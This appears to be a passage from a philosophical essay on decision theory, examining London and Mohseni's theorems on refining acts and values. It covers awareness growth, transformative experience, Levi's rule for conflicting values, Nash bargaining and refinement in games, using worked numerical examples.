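### Whether the agent can trust its own reflection

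The refinement reflection principle requires an agent's forecasts of its own reflection to be unbiased. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* gives a reason to accept such principles. An agent that violates them will give up value to keep itself from acting on a better understanding. Suppose the woman values the mountains at 10 now but is sure that, after thinking, she would value every way of going there at 8 and would stay at home, which is worth 9. By her present values, she should be willing to give up almost 1 point to commit to the mountains before thinking. That seems irrational if she believes thinking would only help her see things more clearly.

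Refining one's values can still be worthwhile when one's forecast is biased. If the woman's values after reflection are accurate, the better version of the trip is at least as good as the average of the two, whatever she predicted beforehand. She might have overrated the mountains and be disappointed, but she would have been just as wrong about them if she had left at once. Bias mainly affects how well she can predict her gain from refinement. That matters when refinement has downsides, because she has to weigh them against the expected gain.

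Inaccurate values after reflection are a more serious problem, and the principle doesn't rule them out, because it constrains the average of the two versions but not the utility of each. Suppose going alone and going with friends are both really worth 10, but when the woman imagines them, her mood shifts each rating at random to somewhere between 4 and 16. The ratings still average 10, so the principle holds, and she still expects refinement to bring her to 12.3. In fact she gets 10 whichever way she goes, and the 17% of the time when both ratings fall below 9, she stays at home and gets 9. Her true average is 9.83, so the reflection has made her slightly worse off.

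If half of each rating's distance from 10 were real and the other half were due to mood, her true average would be about 11.1. Refinement would still be worthwhile, but she would gain less than half of what she expected. To get the full gain, she needs something like the condition Skyrms placed on beliefs: if she supposes that she will rate going alone at 14 after reflection, she must already expect it to be worth 14. The theorem doesn't state this condition because it measures the gain by the agent's values after reflection and assumes those values are right.

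London and Mohseni also assume that the decision to refine carries no information by itself. This assumption can fail in ordinary cases. If the woman questions her holiday plans only when she is exhausted, the urge to reflect is a sign that she needs a rest, and her original values of 10 and 9 are out of date before she refines them. Reflection can also change the options, since her friends may take her hesitation for reluctance and invite someone else.

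An agent needs some basis for forecasting how much a closer look will help. Poh and Horvitz thought that experienced analysts have a feel for how much it usually helps, and that an automated system could collect statistics on it, but they hadn't tested either idea. London and Mohseni point out that people expect to gain more from reflecting on an unfamiliar problem than on a familiar one, which suggests that they already make rough forecasts of this kind.

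The economist Evan Piermont argues that agents who are unaware of some of their options show distinct patterns of preference, which no model based on uncertainty can reproduce, however complex. This is a deeper problem for London and Mohseni's model, which treats the agent's ignorance as uncertainty and assigns a probability to every possible result of reflection. It's hard to see how someone could have precise probabilities for the utilities of two acts that they haven't yet distinguished. The objection is less damaging to the theorem than to the stopping rule, because the theorem needs only an unbiased average and some chance that the versions differ, while the stopping rule requires the agent to quantify the gain from each step.

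### Whether reflection refines values or options

The proof doesn't depend on the agent's values being unsettled, so the theorem applies equally whether she finds a new option or learns about her values. In the first case, she knows exactly what she likes but hasn't noticed that she could go alone. In the second, she has always had both versions of the trip on her list but has never thought about which she would enjoy more. If she rates both at 10 for lack of thought and picks one at random, her expected value is 10, and learning the two utilities raises it to 12.3.

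The benchmark agent also has a single, fixed utility function. In the formal definition, the bounded agent has the same function, applied to fewer propositions. Taken literally, this means the woman's value of 10 for the mountains is already correct as an average, and reflection can only reveal how it divides between the two versions. But in the model, reflection can also change the value of the whole act, so her utilities make more sense as estimates of the benchmark's.

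On this reading, refinement gives the agent a more detailed picture of the utility function by which we finally judge its choices, without replacing that function. The theorem therefore counts against directly maximizing a coarse internal utility function, but not against maximizing expected utility as a standard. The agent refines because it expects to do better, so the decision to refine is itself a case of maximizing expected utility.

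London and Mohseni sometimes claim more than this. The philosopher Isaac Levi modelled inquiry into values as a search for the right weights to give fixed values. London and Mohseni contrast their approach with his, writing that inquiry "can alter values themselves". Elsewhere they say these changes come from making an agent's existing commitments more precise. The two descriptions are compatible if making a commitment more precise counts as altering it, but the alteration is then modest.

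The stronger claim matters for people whose finer values don't exist until they reflect, such as the person with no settled preference between losing their hearing and losing their ability to walk. The proof still holds for them, because it uses only the utilities the agent has after reflecting. But relying only on those utilities makes it too easy to show a gain. Suppose the woman has no view about solitude and company, so she tosses a coin and declares the winner to be worth 16 and the loser 4. Her average is still 10, and she has gained 6 by her new utilities, but few people would say that her holiday has improved.

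London and Mohseni could answer that a coin toss doesn't specify any commitment she already had. This is reasonable, but it appears only in their interpretation of the model, not in the mathematics. Someone who applies the theorem therefore has to judge separately whether the agent, in reflecting, discovered what she already cared about or made something up.

### Becoming aware of new possibilities

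Philosophers and economists have studied a related process called awareness growth, in which an agent comes to consider possibilities that it had overlooked. Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who wants to get rid of an invasive cactus, the prickly pear, and is thinking of releasing a moth that eats it. The conservationist considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus, and not whether the moth might become a pest itself. (When Australia released such a moth in the 1920s, it destroyed the cactus, but some other introduced species did less well.)

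Thinking of the second possibility is useful because the conservationist may then decide against releasing the moth. But it doesn't create a new act, since nobody can choose to release a moth that stays harmless. The gain comes entirely from learning, as it does for the woman when she can't choose between versions of her trip. Awareness growth is also often a surprise, whereas an agent in London and Mohseni's model decides to look for finer versions of a particular act.

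Much of the debate is about how an agent's probabilities should change when its awareness grows. Bradley defends a rule called Reverse Bayesianism in *Decision theory with a human face*. Under this rule, the possibilities the agent already knew about keep their relative probabilities. If someone thinks sun and cloud equally likely and then realises that it might be misty, they should still think sun and cloud equally likely. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) argues that the rule fails in its general form and that no plausible restriction would save it. In her view, we need to consider the attitudes that agents are disposed to have towards propositions they aren't yet aware of.

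Steele and Stefánsson also reject Reverse Bayesianism and defend a weaker rule, Awareness Reflection. If you expect your awareness to grow and nothing else about you to change, your present probability for anything should equal the probability you expect to have later. Suppose you give sun and cloud 0.4 each and leave 0.2 for weather you haven't thought of. You expect that once you think of it, you will be equally likely to give sun 0.6 and cloud 0.2 or the reverse. Your expected probability for each is still 0.4, so you obey Awareness Reflection. But you are certain to break Reverse Bayesianism, because sun and cloud are equally likely now and one will become three times as likely as the other.

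Their argument for Awareness Reflection is that someone who violates it will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that greater awareness will leave you with a probability of 0.4 for sun. On the supposition that it does, your present probability for sun is 0.6. A bookmaker then sells you three bets, at prices that you consider fair:

| Bet | Price | Pays |
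|---|---|---|
| Your probability becomes 0.4 and it is sunny | 0.30 | 1 |
| Your probability doesn't become 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Your probability becomes 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

You have paid 0.70. If your probability doesn't become 0.4, you collect 0.60, a net loss of 0.10. If it does, you collect 0.20 from the third bet. The bookmaker then offers you 0.40 for a bet that pays him 1 if it is sunny, which you now consider a fair price. The first bet pays you whatever you owe him on this one, so you have again received 0.60 and lost 0.10.

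London and Mohseni's model satisfies reflection principles of this kind but not Reverse Bayesianism. When the woman refines her trip to the mountains, the trip as a whole may become more or less likely relative to staying at home, although the acts she hasn't refined keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that you can predict how becoming aware of something new will affect your beliefs about things you already have in mind, such as sun and cloud, without knowing what you will become aware of. This is their reply to the objection that nobody can predict the effects of an idea they haven't had. It is a good defence of their principle, but it covers only part of what London and Mohseni need, because their agent also has expectations about acts it hasn't yet distinguished.

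The catch-all raises a similar question, since it stands for everything the agent hasn't thought of. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that philosophers are wrong to consider catch-alls defective, and that all awareness growth consists in drawing finer distinctions. If so, London and Mohseni can treat the discovery of a new act as a refinement, but their theorem doesn't guarantee a gain from it. The theorem covers only the refinement of a best act, and "something I haven't thought of" is rarely the best act. Splitting the catch-all helps only if it might contain something better than the acts the agent already has.

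### When only experience can tell

The woman can think about solitude before she packs, but someone deciding whether to have a child may be unable to find out beforehand what they most need to know. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls having a child a transformative experience, because people can't know what it will be like for them until it happens. She concludes that the usual principles of rational choice don't apply to such decisions.

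Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, accept that the change is radical but deny that it makes rational choice impossible. They treat it as awareness growth. Before having a child, a person doesn't even know what the possible experiences are. But the person can still ask how someone exactly like them, except more aware, would value the outcome. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the value functions they might have after their awareness grows, then their present value for an outcome should be

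v(outcome) = P(v₁) × v₁(outcome) + P(v₂) × v₂(outcome) + ...

The formula requires the person to be sure that their awareness will grow and that nothing else about them will change. They must also expect the probabilities of events to stay the same and have no preference about which value function they end up with.

Suppose someone values remaining childless at 5. They think there is a 70% chance that, with full awareness, they would value parenthood at 20, and a 30% chance that they would value it at −10. Parenthood then has an expected value of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (−10) = 11, so they should choose it. If they could find out their more aware value first, they would have a child only in the good case, and their expected value would be 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 5 = 15.5. Refinement would therefore be worth 4.5, but the only way to find out is to become a parent, so the best they can do is maximize using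 their present average. London and Mohseni's advice to refine first doesn't help with the part of the decision that only experience can settle.

The average is reliable only if the probabilities used to calculate it are. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that people can base these on others who have had the experience and on how similar decisions turned out. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin had proposed a version of Murphy's law, in which surprises sometimes happen and are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson prefer finer distinctions. For example, someone might have learned that surprises after a career change are moderately good about as often as they are moderately bad. Critics can reply that few people have enough experience of comparable decisions to arrive at figures like 70%.

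An experience may also change what someone fundamentally wants. London and Mohseni exclude such changes from their model, and Steele and Stefánsson's principle applies only when awareness alone changes. Without this restriction, following the principle would lead to bad decisions. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson mention a father who remembers the sleepless nights of raising toddlers and has a vasectomy so that he can't give in to a later wish for another child. Binding his future self this way can be rational, because that self may remember less clearly what small children are like. An agent that wants to keep its goals should resist changes to them, as Omohundro argued about self-modification, but it has no such reason to resist a clearer view of what they imply.

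Learning about something and changing what one wants can be hard to tell apart in practice. A parent who had expected to value family life at 11 and now values it at 20 may have discovered something about it, or may have come to want different things. Steele and Stefánsson concede that the size and direction of a change in someone's beliefs don't show whether it was an improvement. They suggest looking at how the change came about and checking for interference such as mind-altering drugs. This test is less useful for parenthood than for drugs, because caring for a child can teach people what it is like and change what they want at the same time.

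## Reflection when values or agents conflict

Reflection can show someone exactly what two values imply and still leave them unable to weigh one against the other. Take a woman whose colleague has given a poor presentation and asks what she thought of it. Telling the truth scores 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness, and evading the question scores 4 and 6. If she gives kindness a weight w between 0 and 1, then

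U = (1 − w) × honesty + w × kindness

Telling the truth is worth 8 − 5w and evading is worth 4 + 2w, so she should tell the truth if w is below 4/7 and evade if it is above. To maximize directly, she has to choose a value for the weight w, and she may have no grounds for choosing one.

### Choosing without an exchange rate

In *Hard Choices*, Levi (1986) denies that a rational agent needs a single ranking of its options. In an example from the chapter *Value Structures*, Jones owes Smith money and can repay in cash, by cheque, or not at all. Jones's commitment to paying debts puts both kinds of repayment above not repaying, but leaves the order of cash and cheque open rather than ranking them as equals.

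An agent's values therefore permit some ways of evaluating its options and exclude others. Under Levi's rule, which the chapter *Choice and Foreknowledge* sketches, an act is admissible if it is best on at least one permissible evaluation, and a rational agent chooses only admissible acts. So Jones may pay in cash or by cheque. If the woman's values permit every weighting that gives some weight to both honesty and kindness, she may tell the truth or evade.

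The choices this rule allows may not fit any single utility function. Telling the truth and offering to help with the next presentation would be a third act, scoring 8 and 4. In a choice between evasion and either truthful act, both options are admissible. A utility function that treated admissible acts as equally good would therefore have to give all three acts the same value, but the truth with an offer of help is better than the plain truth on every permitted weighting.

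This freedom can leave her with a worse option than the one she started with. She could give up the offer of help for evasion, and then evasion for the plain truth. Each switch is admissible, but the plain truth is less kind than her first choice and no more honest. She can avoid this by refusing anything worse than what she has already given up, but then her choice depends on her history as well as her options.

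Levi's rule can also forbid compromise, because it allows an option only if some weighting makes it best. A half-truth that scored 5 on both values would beat the truth if w were above 0.6, and would beat evasion if w were below 0.5. But on every weighting at least one of the other two acts is worth more than 5.1, so the half-truth is inadmissible when all three are available. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, compare Levi's rule with two others for agents whose probabilities are unsettled. All three reject an option if a single alternative has higher expected utility on every permitted probability. The half-truth would pass that test, since neither alternative beats it on every weighting. Someone torn between two values might well want a middle course. The defence of Levi's rule is that she would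 regret the half-truth whatever weighting she might eventually settle on.

Uncertainty about outcomes adds another difficulty. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, argues that when outcomes may be incommensurable, no decision theory can satisfy all of a handful of individually plausible constraints. For example, you might be unable to rank a week in the mountains against a week at a music festival, even with £10 added to either one. One envelope gives you the mountains if a coin lands heads, the festival if it lands tails, and £10 in both cases. The other gives you the festival on heads and the mountains on tails, with no money. The first envelope offers the same chances of the same holidays plus £10, so it seems you should take it. But however the coin lands, you will be comparing two holidays that you can't rank even with the extra £10, so it also seems that you may take either. Levi's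 rule permits only the first envelope, because its average value is higher on every weighting. That is sensible, but it means giving up the principle that you may choose either option now if you know you could choose either after the toss.

### Finding an act that is best on both values

Levi's closing chapter, *Conflict and Inquiry*, takes up John Dewey's view that a clash between habits, which are roughly what Levi calls value commitments, provokes people to inquire into and revise them. London and Mohseni agree that conflict is a good occasion for reflection, but they have the agent reexamine the acts. Before trying to find the right weight between two values, she can split an act into finer versions and see whether one is best on both.

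The woman might distinguish telling the truth in front of everyone from telling it in private. She thinks the two are equally likely if she tells the truth, so her present scores of 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness should equal the average scores she expects after reflection. Here are two possible results, with the honesty score first and the kindness score second.

| | Dilemma disappears | Dilemma remains |
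|---|---|---|
| Evade the question | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Tell the truth in public | 7, −1 | 9, 1 |
| Tell the truth in private | 9, 7 | 7, 5 |

In the first case, telling the truth in private is best on both values, so she can choose it without weighting them. In the second, evasion is still the kindest act, and telling the truth in public is still the most honest. All three acts are now admissible under Levi's rule, so she has more options but no better way to choose among them.

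London and Mohseni's theorem concerns an agent with two acts and two values that favour different acts. If the agent believes reflection might show any of a range of results in which one option is best on both values, then reflection has a positive probability of resolving the dilemma. This is close to a tautology, since the theorem assumes that such results are possible and concludes that they have some chance of happening.

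The chance that the dilemma disappears depends on how kindness and honesty are related. Suppose there are two ways of telling the truth, with an average kindness of 3. One is kinder than average and the other is less kind by the same amount, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. The kinder way is kinder than evasion if that amount is more than 3, which happens 40% of the time. If kindness and honesty are unrelated, the kinder way is also the more honest one half the time, so the dilemma disappears 20% of the time. If the kinder way is always the less honest one, the dilemma never disappears.

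London and Mohseni call their condition mild because it fails only if the agent is certain that no version could be best on both values. They think that to be certain of this, the agent would have to know precisely how its values divide between the versions. But knowing a limit can be enough, since someone may be sure that every way of breaking bad news is less kind than silence even if they know nothing else about the options. Levi also holds that agents can often reduce a conflict but can't always eliminate it.

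A resolved dilemma can also come back. If the woman looks more closely at evasion, she may think of changing the subject with a compliment, which scores 3 for honesty and 8 for kindness. Telling the truth in private is then no longer the kindest act, so she needs to weight honesty against kindness after all.

### The arborist and the baker

Two people with different values can be in a similar position. An arborist and a baker both want the same orange, and each assumes that whatever one gains the other must lose. The arborist wants the seeds, which are in the fruit, and the baker wants the rind. If they work out why they want the orange before cutting it in half, the arborist can take all the fruit and the baker all the rind.

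Suppose the arborist puts a weight of 0.9 on the fruit and 0.1 on the rind, and the baker does the opposite. If utility is proportional to the share of each part received, half the orange is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to either of them. If the arborist gets all the fruit and the baker gets all the rind, each has a utility of 0.9.

To predict what two such people would agree on, London and Mohseni use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. If u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get if talks fail, they choose the agreement that maximizes

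(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Nash proved that this is the only solution that meets four conditions: no other agreement is better for one party without being worse for the other, parties in identical positions get the same, the units of utility don't matter, and removing agreements the parties would not have chosen makes no difference. If failing to agree is worth 0 to both, the product for the orange is 0.25 when they can only divide it whole and 0.81 when they separate the parts.

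In London and Mohseni's bargaining theorem, two parties in symmetric positions divide one resource. Through reflection, they learn that the resource has two parts, which they can divide independently. Each party's utility is a weighted sum of the values of its two shares, and each additional bit of a part is worth less than the one before. The value a party places on a share of the whole before reflection must equal the value it expects the same share of both parts to have afterward. If there is some chance that the parties' weights differ, then by the theorem both can expect strictly more from bargaining after reflection than before.

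This is because different weights allow a trade that benefits both parties. The arborist can give up rind for fruit at a rate that suits the baker. London and Mohseni also show that the gains grow as the weights move apart. In the linear example with opposite weights, each party gets 0.6 if the larger weight is 0.6, and 1 if each cares about only one part. If both put 0.9 on the fruit, separating the parts gains them nothing.

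### Who gets the gains

Two parties may not agree on a trade even if it would benefit both. London and Mohseni's argument relies on the claim that Nash's solution never gives either party less when more agreements become possible. That claim is false in general, which is why Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975.

The orange can show the problem if the arborist's weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1 but the baker puts 0.6 on the fruit and 0.4 on the rind. Each values the first half of either part at the full rate and the rest at half that rate, so a whole part counts as 0.75 and half a part as 0.5.

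| Agreement | Arborist | Baker | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everything each | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Arborist gets 64% of the fruit, baker the rest of the orange | 0.513 | 0.516 | 0.265 |
| Arborist gets half the fruit, baker the rest of the orange | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.270 |

The second agreement is better for both parties than cutting the orange in half, but Nash's solution picks the third, which leaves the arborist worse off than before they reflected. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption. If each party is equally likely to end up in either position, both still gain on average, since the mean of 0.45 and 0.6 is above 0.5. Neither can lose if each can insist on the even split when talks fail. (The theorem requires the value of each part to follow a smooth curve, and this example uses two straight segments, but bending them very slightly would hardly change the numbers.)

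The theorem also assumes that both parties know the true weights. In the original linear example, the arborist could pretend to put 0.4 on the fruit and 0.6 on the rind. Nash's solution would then give the arborist all the fruit and a sixth of the rind. By their true weights, the arborist's utility rises from 0.9 to about 0.92 and the baker's falls from 0.9 to 0.75. People who expect this may be reluctant to say what they want, and without that information they can't find the better division.

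### Why information can hurt a player

In a game, what one player knows can change what another player does, and that response can change what the first player's options are worth. Good's theorem that free information can't lower expected utility assumes that learning leaves the agent's options unchanged.

A woman is selling a used car that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good car is worth 80 to her and 100 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth 0 to her and 20 to the buyer. If neither knows which it is, the car is worth 40 to her and 60 to the buyer on average, so they can trade at 50 and each gain an expected 10.

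Suppose a mechanic now tells her for free whether the car is good, and the buyer knows she asked. She won't sell a good car for less than 80, and the buyer won't pay 80 for a car that is worth 60 on average. Only bad cars can therefore sell, at a price of perhaps 10. She gains 10 half the time, or 5 on average, which is half of what she expected to gain without the information. This loss comes entirely from the buyer's response, because if she had learned in secret, she could have kept a good car and sold a bad one for 50, for an average gain of 25.

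### Refinement in zero-sum games

Since information can backfire like this, refining one's acts might too. London and Mohseni argue that refining them still helps in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss and cooperation looks hopeless.

A newcomer wants to trade at the same market as an established cake seller, who wants to be left alone. Each chooses between the north and south markets without knowing the other's choice. If they meet, the newcomer gets 1 and the cake seller gets −1. If they don't, the payoffs are reversed. In the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, both choose at random and average 0.

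The newcomer now splits "go north" into going north to sell coffee and going north to sell cakes. On average, the two versions are as good for each trader as the original act. Suppose selling coffee brings customers to both stalls and adds 0.4 to each trader's payoff wherever the cake seller goes, while selling cakes subtracts 0.4 from each. The newcomer then never sells cakes, and in the new equilibrium each trader averages 0.2.

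The general theorem covers games with two players, two acts each and a single equilibrium in which both players randomize. One player splits an act, and the expected change in every payoff is zero. The players share beliefs about what the split might show and know the payoffs of the new game. London and Mohseni conclude that the players' total payoff is then expected to rise above zero, provided they reach the equilibrium with the highest total. If one version of the split act is better for both players, they keep it and drop the other, so the good results count for more than the bad ones.

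The theorem has two forms, and neither is quite right. According to the first, if changes in the two players' payoffs are independent, both players can expect to gain. The table shows what happens when the version of "go north" that is better for the newcomer adds 0.4 to the newcomer's payoff and has various effects on the cake seller's. The other version has the opposite effects.

| Effect on the cake seller | Newcomer's average | Cake seller's average | Total |
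|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

If the first two rows are equally likely, the expected total is 0.2, all of which goes to the newcomer. The newcomer picks the version they prefer, and when the changes are independent, this choice is as likely to hurt the cake seller as to help. In their own calculation, London and Mohseni at first find no gain for the other player. They then argue that the equilibrium with the highest total must share the gains, but this game has only one equilibrium.

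The other form is only that the total rises, and it replaces independence with the weaker assumption that the changes aren't perfectly opposed. That assumption doesn't guarantee that the total rises. Suppose there is a 90% chance of the third row and a 10% chance that the newcomer's preferred version adds 0.8 to the cake seller's payoff. The changes are then not perfectly opposed, and each still averages zero, but the expected total is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.6 = −0.12. The argument for this form assumes that total welfare averages zero when the players disagree about which version is better, and doesn't account for the fact that only one of them chooses the version.

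The result therefore depends on independence, which is a strong assumption about rivals. The newcomer's best ideas for attracting customers may well be the ones that take most from the cake seller. The result also concerns the best equilibrium, but large changes in payoffs can create several, and the theorem doesn't show that the players will reach the one with the highest total.

In some games the players' total payoff can't change. A chess player may win more often by dividing "advance the king's pawn" into advancing it to prepare a gambit and advancing it to play quietly. The opponent then loses more often, because the rules make one player's win the other's loss however finely the moves are described. London and Mohseni accept that their result doesn't apply to chess or poker, and expect such fixed opposition to be unusual in markets and diplomacy.

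But the theorem gives no assurance for games that already offer mutual gains, and refinement can hurt everyone in these games. For example, a builder who has never distinguished good materials from cheap ones might use each half the time. Good materials give the builder 2 and the homeowner 2, while cheap ones give the builder 3 and the homeowner −1. On average the job is worth 2.5 to the builder and 0.5 to the homeowner, so the homeowner hires the builder. Once the builder learns the difference, cheap materials are the builder's better choice on every job. A homeowner who knows this hires nobody, and both get 0. The builder could avoid this loss by signing a contract to use good materials, if the homeowner could enforce it.
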